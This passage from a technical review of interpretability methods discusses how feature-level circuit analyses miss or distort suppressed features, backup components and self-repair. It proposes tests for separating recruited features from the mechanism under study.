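Ameisen and colleagues applied matching perturbations to the two models and report, one layer later, a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the effects and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of one effect to match the other leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Nearly all the error therefore seems to come from a difference in the effects' direction rather than their size.

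As the discrepancies grew over later layers, larger dictionaries did worse on the size of the effects and showed signs of doing slightly worse on their direction, so training a larger dictionary may not solve the problem. However, the tests compared overall effects and did not measure how often the replacement model recruits features wrongly.

Iterative patching has a related weakness because it re-encodes an altered stream at every layer in its range. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent problem for sparse autoencoders in *ReSAE*, replacing activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Each autoencoder had learned from clean activations, but during joint replacement the later ones received activations changed by earlier replacements. The model's normal predictions were harder to recover in this setting than when every autoencoder received clean input.

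With ordinary autoencoders, however, replacing all four layers together did less damage than the sum of the four separate replacements, especially when few features were active. Single-layer tests would therefore have been a poor guide to the joint result. Poduval and colleagues instead trained each later autoencoder only on what a linear prediction from the previous selected layer could not explain. This made the effect of joint replacement more predictable. It also preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary autoencoders did with 160 or 320 active features per layer, but worse with very few. They did not test cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

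### Circuits that skip intermediate steps

A CLT can reproduce every MLP output and still describe the wrong computation. Researchers argued in 2025 and 2026 that its training objective encourages this. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

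$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The one neuron in the second layer combines them as $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 inputs, with enough pressure towards sparsity, reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The resulting circuit goes from the inputs to the answer in one step, whereas the network takes two.

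The network and the CLT respond differently to an intervention on the intermediate step. When $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. Deleting $e$ reduces $i$ to 0 in the network. In the CLT, the first-layer features have already written the answer, so $i$ stays at 1 unless the unusual input activates a second-layer feature. Iterative patching with this CLT would therefore miss the network's real response.

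The proposed cause is that the sparsity penalty rises less when an active feature writes to more layers than when another feature activates. In these CLTs, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature makes two writes of length 1, their joint length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features making one write each have a total length of 2. A shortcut that reconstructs the output equally well therefore has a lower penalty than the true sequence of steps.

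There is some evidence of this in language models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's direct contributions to the top output came from its first two layers, while those of per-layer transcoders were spread across the layers. But a CLT feature's writes to later layers count towards the layer where the feature starts, so even a faithful CLT should lean towards early layers. The imbalance alone doesn't show that real steps are missing.

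Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read and avoids repeating the same information. However, in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also appeared to reinforce one another, and the CLT graph hides this interaction. They acknowledge that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful.

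One critic of the argument asked whether the shortcut matters, since a single MLP layer could compute the toy function. The reply was that a circuit should explain how this particular network gets its answer, and this network uses two steps. The same critic thought that a case study in Gemma, where the CLT lacked a feature that per-layer transcoders had found, might show only that this CLT missed one feature. This alternative is reasonable because real language models have no known true circuit to check against.

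The proposed cause, the discount on extra writes, may not be the whole explanation. In an informal experiment, one researcher trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a penalty that added up each layer's decoder length separately, which should remove the discount. The distribution of active features across layers barely changed.

The deepest disagreement was about what counts as unfaithful. Another critic thought a wrong circuit mattered only if it made wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than 1 and −1. The reply was that two different algorithms can give the same output on every input, so good predictions don't guarantee the right mechanism. Even the critic's narrower standard is hard to meet in research on recruited features, because interventions routinely create states that neither the model nor its dictionary was trained on.

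## What a circuit read from baseline activity leaves out

A circuit that includes only features active at baseline avoids these artefacts, but it leaves out features that were inactive because something suppressed them, and their inactivity may partly explain the output. It also leaves out backups, which add nothing to the output on the original prompt but affect what happens when another component fails.

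### The known-entity circuit

Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example of how inactive features can matter in their study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about Batkin, but a sport usually comes next in such a sentence, so a guess was reasonable. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

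In the graph for the apology, sports features promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes apologising and outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that activate on nearly any chat prompt, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this, and they also seem to activate by default whenever a name appears, since their inputs are the name's tokens and a general feature for first names.

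On the Jordan prompt, features related to Jordan activate known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Each "can't answer" feature is then either inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt.

A graph traced back from the model's answer, "Basketball", would show what promotes that word but not why the model answered at all. The model answered because other features suppressed its "can't answer" features, and the graph has no nodes for inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced a graph back from the "can't answer" features.

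The researchers tested the circuit on these prompts and on requests to name a paper by a particular author. The model declined to name one by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. It credited Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, so the model may have recognised his name and answered without knowing a correct answer.

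| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unfamiliar-name features | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Activate known-answer features | An invented answer |
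| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | "Can't answer" features rise, and eventually a refusal |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt should have produced a refusal and didn't. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Still, the "can't answer" features activate without intervention on ordinary prompts such as the one about Batkin. If inhibiting the known-answer features switches on a "can't answer" feature, that feature helps to explain the original answer.

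An attribution graph can show inhibition of a feature only when the inhibition is incomplete. Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero receives +3 from some features and −2 from others. Its pre-activation is 1, so the graph includes it and its negative edges. If the inhibition grows to −4, the pre-activation is −1, and the feature disappears from the graph along with the edges that suppressed it. Output logits have no threshold, so inhibition can't remove them this way. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their research model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph showed basketball features with negative edges to the logit for "football".

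*DifFRACT* reports suppressor features in an image-generating model too. Their negative edges suppress features for a competing concept, so replacing the concept that is present with the competing one requires changing both the present concept and the suppressor features.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

A backup can be inactive for the same arithmetical reason as a "can't answer" feature, but it would promote the same output instead of a different one. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy of how an effect can have a spare cause. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown hers.

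With overdetermination, two paths are active at baseline, so an attribution graph can include both, but ablating either one alone does not change the output. With pre-emption, the second path can be silent at baseline. The graph then omits it, and it appears only when a researcher ablates the first path.

Mueller's claim that a simple ablation would find the first path in a case of pre-emption holds only if the backup makes up for just part of the loss. In the three-unit network, ablating $A$ removes 4 from the logit and $C$ restores 3, so the logit falls by 1. If $C$ restored all 4, the ablation would have no effect and $A$ would look irrelevant as well. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem for the name movers by measuring each head's direct effect, without letting other heads respond.

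When Mueller wrote in 2024, the known examples in large language models were the backup heads and the Hydra effect, both cases of pre-emption. Mueller points out that when one effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues make even the backup heads a less clear example, since several of them already responded to the name movers in the clean run. A sparse feature below its threshold could be a clearer one, because it contributes exactly nothing until a change pushes it past that threshold.

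### Why removing one input of an OR gate reveals nothing

Small logic gates show exactly how an ablation can miss a cause. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this OR gate for two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$\text{OR}(x, y) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

With both inputs at 1, the ReLU unit has a pre-activation of −1, so it is inactive and the output is 1. Removing either input alone raises the pre-activation to 0, so the unit stays inactive and the output stays at 1. Removing both raises the pre-activation to 1, which activates the unit and lowers the output to 0.

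The unit that makes this an OR gate is inactive whenever the output is 1, so a graph of active units would trace the output to the constant and omit both inputs. The unit would appear only as a recruited feature after both inputs were ablated.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with an OR gate and used it to test three automated ways of finding circuits. Their own method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and restores a connection only if removing it changes the output by more than a set amount. It removed one of the gate's inputs because the other was enough, then kept the other. HISP, which relies on gradients, found neither input because the gradient through an inactive ReLU unit is zero. Subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components, found one input and several nodes that don't belong to the gate.

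Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend this analysis to three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. For two inputs, the outputs are:

| Inputs present | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most circuit searches use noising, which starts from a clean run and replaces activations with those from a corrupted prompt. Removing one of two active inputs this way changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not an OR gate. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores clean activations. Restoring one input when neither is active changes the output of an OR or ADDER gate but not an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds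 it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

The labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. If noising keeps far more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues gave both circuits the same number of connections. This kept a measure of the mismatch acceptably low, but it doesn't guarantee that each label is right.

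Chen and colleagues applied the combined search to three tasks in GPT-2 small, including indirect object identification. Deleting the circuits it found did more damage than deleting circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For indirect object identification, pairs of 1,000-connection ACDC circuits differed in about 22 fewer connections on average than pairs found by noising alone. The OR gates mostly received connections from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable parts. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's normal output no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is so far mostly theoretical.

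Denoising may not reveal a silent backup, because the backup's activation in the clean run is zero and restoring that activation adds nothing. Restoring an input that excites the backup could reveal it, provided the input that suppresses it stays corrupted. This is feasible for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small but much harder for millions of silent features.

Mueller recommends ablating active components, injecting high activations into inactive ones, and keeping a component if either test affects the behaviour. Injection would show that $C$ can raise the logit, but not that $C$ switches on when $A$ fails. Any feature that promotes the right word would pass the same test.

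### Does a silent backup belong to the circuit?

By the standard that Wang and colleagues set, it does. Their completeness criterion requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike even after researchers remove any part of the circuit from both. Let $M$ be the model, $G$ the circuit, $K$ any subset of the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. To calculate $F(G)$, they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit. The incompleteness score is

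$$|F(G \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every choice of $K$.

The three-unit network shows how this detects a backup. Let the circuit be $A$ and $B$, use zero ablation, and measure the logit. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both give 4, so the circuit looks perfect. If $K$ is $A$, the circuit gives 0 while the model gives 3, because $C$ switches on. The score is 3, and adding $C$ to the circuit lowers it to 0.

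Wang and colleagues therefore include the backup name movers in their circuit of 26 heads. They also require each head to affect the score, but other heads may be removed first. Otherwise, a backup that matters only after the name movers are removed would fail the test. Every head in the circuit passed, changing the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the model's normal performance than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 in the logit difference instead of 0.46. But when random sets of heads or a whole class of heads were removed, the simpler circuit did much worse than the model. A close match on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

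The team's own 26-head circuit also fails the criterion. Its heads form about 67 million subsets, so the team tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, but the greedy search reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

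An attribution graph would be even harder to check. One pruned graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for an acronym has 55 nodes and therefore about 36 quadrillion subsets. Chen and colleagues avoid searching the subsets by deleting the whole circuit and measuring how much worse the model does. In the three-unit network, deleting $A$ and $B$ leaves a logit of 3, so this test also shows that the circuit is missing something. But it checks only one removal, and a circuit could pass it by including a component that the model needs for every task.

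On the opposing view, a circuit explains only what ran on the given input. This view is implicit in how researchers build attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues set out to explain individual prompts rather than a whole task, and they call necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion" because a mechanism can be important even if the output doesn't strictly need it. An account of this kind leaves out $C$, because $C$ contributed nothing at baseline and the logit would have been 4 without it.

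An explanation of what produced a particular output can omit the backup, but anyone who wants to predict the effect of an ablation, or to remove a behaviour from a model, has to account for it. The wrong prediction for the loss of $A$ doesn't refute the explanation of the baseline output, but it does show that the explanation can't be used to predict what the model would do without $A$.

Researchers might accept missing some backups in exchange for a readable circuit. Mueller objects that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. If so, leaving out redundant causes would bias the overall picture as well as make it less detailed.

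The "can't answer" features are a harder case for the view that only active features count. They add nothing to "Basketball", just as $C$ adds nothing to the baseline logit. But an active $C$ would only have raised a logit that was already high, whereas the model would probably have apologised if the "can't answer" features had been strongly active. The answer about Jordan therefore depended on those features being inactive, so even an explanation of a single prompt should include suppressed features that would have changed the answer.

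### Finding the silent features that matter

Nobody can inspect millions of inactive features one by one. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This greatly narrows the search and returns only features that a natural prompt can activate. However, the researcher has to guess the right contrast, and the comparison misses any feature that is inactive on both prompts, even if a mixture of the two would activate it.

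A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph as a target. Its incoming edges then show what excites and what suppresses it, and their sum shows how far it is below its threshold. Mueller did something similar for an active feature in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had found a feature that promotes the next item in a series, but nothing in their circuit led to it, because the circuit left out components that affected only other features. Mueller traced a new circuit back from this feature and found features for specific numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

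The researcher has to trace a silent feature back from its pre-activation, because its activation stays at zero under small changes. Ameisen and colleagues note that adding suspected features gives up some of the main benefit of attribution graphs, which is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

Ranking connections across many prompts needs no hypothesis, but adjusting the ranking for co-activation shrinks inhibitory weights. The formula that Ameisen and colleagues use, target-weighted expected residual attribution, shows by how much:

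$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. Suppose a known-entity feature has a weight of −2 to a "can't answer" feature and silences it every time. The two are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ and the adjusted weight are both zero. A suppressor that sometimes fails would get a nonzero adjusted weight, so the ranking hides inhibition most completely when the inhibition always works. Interference weights between unrelated features are also adjusted to zero if the features never activate together, so a zero could mean either complete inhibition or interference.

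A better test is whether the target would have been active without the suppressor. Searching for features "one ablation away" from activity would apply this test, but Ameisen and colleagues mention the search only as a possibility. It could also find features that become active only because of interference, and it would miss many features with more than one suppressor. If a feature is 1.5 below its threshold and two active features each contribute −1, ablating either suppressor leaves the feature inactive, but ablating both activates it. The "can't answer" features could easily be like this, since both known-entity and known-answer features inhibit them.

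*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes a systematic search of this type, though in models of single-cell gene activity rather than language models. In its largest experiment, ablating 120 features produced 52,116 effects that passed cut-offs for size and consistency, across 26,338 target features. About 80% of the effects were decreases. The paper calls these connections inhibitory, which reverses the usual meaning, since a source presumably excites a target that weakens when the source is ablated.

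The other 20%, or about 10,400 effects, were increases, which the paper attributes to release from suppression. Across three other experiments, the share of increases ranged from about 11% to 35%. A feature can increase from a nonzero baseline, so these figures are upper limits on the share of effects that were recruitment. The 120 source features were also a small sample, 30 from each of four layers with 4,608 features apiece. Even so, the largest experiment averaged about 86 increases per ablated feature. If language models behave similarly, ablating one feature at a time across a whole attribution graph could produce thousands of candidates, and researchers would still have to work out which ones matter.

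## Separating recruited features from the mechanism under study

A researcher can find out which of these candidates matter by testing the features that each intervention switches on, one intervention at a time. Researchers already use most of the relevant tests on attention heads, whole circuits or features that are active at baseline. Applying them in sequence to recruited sparse features is a proposal, and no published study appears to have done it.

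### Recording what changed

The researcher starts by recording every feature's pre-activation and activation with and without the intervention, at every layer and token position. Each feature that changes falls into one of four groups, which the three-unit network illustrates:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakened | $B$ falls from 2 to 1 when the steering factor on $A$ is 0.5 |
| Strengthened | $B$ rises from 2 to 4 when the factor is 2 |
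| Silenced | $B$ falls from 2 to 0 when the factor is 0 |
| Recruited | $C$ rises from 0 to 3 when the factor is 0 |

Researchers routinely record activations, and it is useful to check the baseline values even of the features they set by hand. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, steered rhyme features in four small open models to change the last word of a line of verse. Steering had an effect at only one position, nearly always the last token of the prompt. The features that the experiment "suppressed" were already inactive there, so the intervention added the reverse of what those features normally write instead of removing anything.

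Sorting features this way assumes that the dictionary still describes the model's activity after the intervention. Reconstruction errors can push a feature just over its threshold, so running the same procedure with a steering factor of 1, which changes nothing, is a useful control. If a feature switches on in that run, the procedure itself activated it. Recruited features also may not affect the output, especially in layers that constrained patching clamps.

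### Holding recruited features silent

To measure how much the recruited features contribute, the researcher repeats the intervention but holds at zero every feature that was silent at baseline. Features that were active at baseline respond as usual. In the three-unit network, ablating $A$ still silences $B$, but $C$ now stays at 0 and the logit falls to 0. The observed change of −1 therefore splits into two parts:

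$$\underbrace{3 - 4}_{-1,\ \text{observed}} = \underbrace{(0 - 4)}_{-4,\ C \text{ held at } 0} + \underbrace{(3 - 0)}_{+3,\ C \text{ free to respond}}$$

With $C$ held at 0, the effect is −4, as the baseline graph predicted. The graph was therefore accurate for the features it contained, and the whole mismatch came from $C$. If the effect had still differed from the prediction, recruitment could not have been the full explanation.

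Gong and colleagues ran a close equivalent of this test on attention heads, so the idea is established for larger components. After they ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random figure varied widely.

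Freezing the documented backups removed only about half of the 1.11 they had gained. Other heads may have compensated in turn, or the final normalisation may have changed how much each contribution counted. Clamping is itself an intervention and can cause further responses. The researcher should therefore hold every feature that was silent at baseline at zero, not only those on the original list of recruits.

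That rule is easy to apply in iterative patching, because the procedure computes every feature at each layer and can reset the unwanted ones before decoding. It is harder in the original model, which has no dictionary features to reset, so the researcher has to subtract what each recruited feature would write. For a cross-layer feature, this again risks double counting. Part of the response may also remain in near-duplicate features or in activity that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

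The −4 also isn't free of self-repair, because it includes the effect of any active features that stopped opposing the answer. A run in which $A$ is missing while $C$ stays inactive may be even less natural than the ablation, since $C$ would normally respond to the loss of $A$.

### When recruited features interact

With several recruited features, the size of each one's share can depend on the order in which the researcher removes them. Suppose the network has another unit that adds its activation to the logit:

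$$R = \text{ReLU}(2 - A - C/3)$$

At baseline $R$ is silent, because $A$ is 4. After the ablation of $A$, $C$ is 3 and $R$ is 1, so the logit is 4 and appears not to have changed at all. The result of holding the two recruits silent is as follows:

| Features held silent after the ablation | $C$ | $R$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| $C$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $R$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

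Removing $C$ first lowers the logit by 2, and then removing $R$ lowers it by another 2. If $R$ is removed first, the logit falls by 1, and then removing $C$ lowers it by another 3. The effect attributed to $C$ is therefore 2 or 3, depending on the order, because $C$ partly suppresses $R$.

The joint contribution of 4 doesn't depend on the order, so it is the safest figure to report. The interaction is also well defined. Removing both recruits causes a drop of 4, while removing only $C$ causes a drop of 2 and removing only $R$ causes a drop of 1, so the interaction is 1. Gong and colleagues prove a general version for any number of components, in which the joint effect is a sum of individual effects, pairwise interactions and interactions among larger groups. A researcher can also average over all orders, which assigns 2.5 to $C$ and 1.5 to $R$, but this is a convention for dividing credit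 and doesn't correspond to anything the network computes.

### Ablating a component and its suspected backup

Joint ablation is an established way to find backups. In the three-unit network, ablating $A$ alone lowers the logit by 1, ablating $C$ alone doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 4. The additional drop of 3 shows that $C$ affects the logit only when $A$ is ablated.

Ablating a sparse feature that is silent at baseline is the same as clamping it to its baseline value, since both set it to zero. The two operations differ for an attention head, because clamping keeps the head's baseline contribution and blocks only its response to the intervention, whereas ablation removes both.

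Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation ranks components by how much their effect grows when another component is ablated. In the three-unit network, ablating $A$ raises the effect of ablating $C$ from 0 to 3, while the effect of ablating $B$ falls from 2 to 0 because $B$ depends on $A$. The sign of the change therefore distinguishes a backup from an ordinary intermediate step.

The team also prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both show no activity, no gradient and no ablation effect there. This fits the results on GPT-2 small, where single ablations in the intact model scored 0.60 at finding the backups, little better than guessing, while the team's own method scored 0.94.

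Results beyond that circuit are weaker. Growth in a head's effect agreed with its measured contribution to repair in 11 of 12 tests on several kinds of attention head, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. Heads chosen by this score beat random heads in all eight other models, but they beat each model's next-ranked induction heads in only five of them.

Growth alone doesn't prove recruitment, because two features that are both active at baseline, and either of which is enough for the output, show the same pattern. Researchers need the recorded baseline activations to rule this out. These recordings also make the method practical. Gong and colleagues had only 141 candidate heads, and testing millions of silent features would be impractical, but a researcher who has already recorded which features switched on can test only those.

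A broader version of the test looks for a whole backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit that accounted for at least 85% of the measured behaviour, ran the same discovery method on what remained, and found no strong, compact replacement. According to the paper, a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections or served a different objective. This kind of negative result therefore rules out only backups that resemble the original circuit.

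### Varying the strength of the intervention

Varying the intervention strength can distinguish a feature that switches on from one that was responding all along. Ahmad and colleagues established this for neurons and attention heads in their dose experiments. Recruitment should show up as a kink in the logit curve.

For sparse features, the test can be more exact because the recorded pre-activations predict where the kink should be. For $C$, a shortfall of 1 and an edge of −4 from $A$ predict a kink at a steering factor of 0.75, which is where the curve bends. If a real curve bent elsewhere, either another feature would be responsible or the linear prediction would have failed.

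This comparison matters because not every kink comes from recruitment. The logit curve also bends at $A = 0$, where $B$ becomes inactive, and changes in attention and normalisation can bend it too. Conversely, dozens of recruited features with weak effects could together produce a curve that looks smooth if they switch on at different doses. The researcher should therefore plot individual features alongside the logit, and plot each prompt separately, since averaging over prompts smooths out kinks.

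The steering factor at which a recruited feature switches on also helps to show whether it is an artefact. Factors between 1 and 0 only reduce or remove the steered feature's normal activation. Factors below 0 supply an input that the steered feature could never provide in an ordinary run, so recruited features that appear only at negative factors are more suspect. They are not necessarily artefacts, because strong negative steering may be compensating for other members of a feature group that the researcher failed to ablate. Ablating the whole group together would help to settle this.

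No single strength works as a standard for every model. Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 on seven combinations of model, dictionary and rhyme, and the most effective strength ranged from 1 to 25. Different models tested at the same strength could therefore give different results for reasons unrelated to their circuits.

### Comparing patching procedures and leaving out the dictionary

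Running the same intervention under several patching procedures takes little compute and shows how much of the effect depends on other features responding. It doesn't show which features responded or whether any were silent beforehand, but the run with recruited features held silent does.

A high ratio of direct effect to total effect is a convenient warning sign of cancellation. In the three-unit network, the ratio is −2 divided by −1, or 2, because the responses of later units cancel half of the direct effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used the same ratio to look for cancellation in language models. Two of the most badly underestimated components they highlight had ratios of about 5 and 12. However, a high ratio could just as easily come from an active feature that stopped opposing the answer as from a recruited feature.

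Comparing iterative patching with a short constrained range also tests the dictionary, because the original model's MLPs generate more of the response in the constrained run. If a recruited feature appears only in the iterative run, the replacement model is the most likely cause. If it appears in both, the researcher can subtract its contribution from the original model's MLP outputs and check whether the model's output changes as expected. Repeating the comparison with attention free to change is also worthwhile.

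A more drastic check is to intervene without using the dictionary, as Jacopin did for rhyme planning. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme at the newline before it writes the line, but steering dictionary features at the newline didn't change the rhyme in the small open models, possibly because the dictionaries lacked the right features. Jacopin therefore replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. Missing dictionary features therefore probably don't fully explain why steering failed.

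Patching a whole stream tests whether the model responds, but it changes far more than one feature. A positive result would confirm that the information at that position matters, but not that any particular recruited feature does.

### Random controls

A feature may switch on because of the specific component the researcher changed, or because the model reacts to any disturbance of that size. Control interventions, an established practice for both steering and patching, help tell these apart.

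Jacopin's results show why controls with random features are needed. When random features replaced the injected rhyme feature, most of them also had their greatest effect on their own top tokens at the last position. The location of the effect was therefore mostly a general property of steering next to the output, and not good evidence of where the model commits to a rhyme. In the Gemma model, however, the size of the effect was specific to the rhyme feature, which raised its word to a probability of 0.48, while no random feature raised its own top token above 0.000004. In one Qwen model, the rhyme feature had only four times the effect of the strongest random feature, and Jacopin didn't count that as evidence of a specific effect.

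For recruitment, the equivalent control is to add a random direction of the same length and see whether the same features switch on. This comparison may be too easy. Ameisen and colleagues point out that random directions can fall in relatively inactive dimensions, so they may recruit little because they barely affect the model. A stricter control is to ablate a different active feature that has a similar effect on the output. Gong and colleagues looked for such matches for the name movers by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 closest in effect and depth.

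When the intervention inserts values from another prompt, the choice of that prompt needs a control too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with one from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses unrelated tokens, and with patches to an equal number of random heads. It attributes the effect to the circuit only if the real patch does better than both controls.

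A recruited feature that also appears in many controls is weak evidence about the circuit under study. It could still be part of a real mechanism, since a model might have features that respond to unusual internal states in general.

### Checking natural inputs

If a recruited feature belongs to a mechanism that the model ordinarily uses, some natural inputs should activate it in a context that fits its supposed role. Researchers already collect such examples to label features. Ameisen and colleagues show text that activates each feature at levels from its maximum down to zero. With these examples, a researcher can check whether the contexts resemble the prompt under study and whether the recruited activation is within the feature's natural range. If $C$ never exceeded 3 on natural text, its value of 7 at a steering factor of −1 would be suspicious, even though the feature itself is real.

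The best examples come from contrasting prompts, where a natural change to the input turns off the feature that the researcher ablated. If the recruited feature also activates after that change, the ablation probably reproduced something the model does without intervention.

It also helps to repeat the intervention with a value taken from such a prompt instead of zero or a negative multiple. The evidence for this comes from a related question, how to corrupt an input before patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding random noise to key words with swapping those words for similar ones. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times higher than swaps did. In GPT-2 small, noise made one early attention head seem to harm performance, although the head helps on clean prompts, and its usual attention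 pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda regard this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms.

Checking natural examples can produce errors in both directions, because a rare feature might not appear in the sample and a loose label can make almost any context seem to fit. A feature can also occur naturally, but not in combination with the rest of the altered state, so the check is more convincing when the features that usually activate with it are active too.

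### What gradient methods can detect

Running a separate experiment for every component takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching therefore estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the output at baseline. That gradient is zero through any inactive feature, no matter how far the feature is below its threshold. In the three-unit network, the gradient gives an estimate of −4 for ablating $A$ and no information about $C$.

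In 2024, Kramár and colleagues addressed two related failures with AtP\*. The first occurs when attention is saturated, so its gradient is nearly zero even though a larger change would shift the attention. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. The second occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in one makes the estimate far too small. To address this, AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates.

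Neither repair helps with a silent feature. The first applies only to attention. The second only rearranges existing gradients, and the gradient through a silent feature is zero.

Averaging gradients along the path from the old value to the new one helps. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses ten equally spaced values, which for $A$ run from 0 to 3.6. The slope of the logit is 1 at the two values above 3 and 0 at the other eight (taking the slope at 0 from the right), so the estimate is 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8, close to the true −1.

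The choice of path matters, however. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a popular version, EAP-IG, which moves gradually from one prompt's input embeddings to another's and so avoids relying on a single flat point. But a feature that only an internal intervention can recruit might stay inactive along the whole path. *EAP-GP* (2025) also tries to reduce the problem of flat regions. It takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), but can do better where the straight path crosses such regions.

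Another approach corrects for curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how later parts of the network respond, and very little from the curvature of the patched component itself. The paper's correction uses the second derivative of the output, and a multi-step version reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper also defines a reliability score that flags an estimate when the curvature term is large compared with the estimate.

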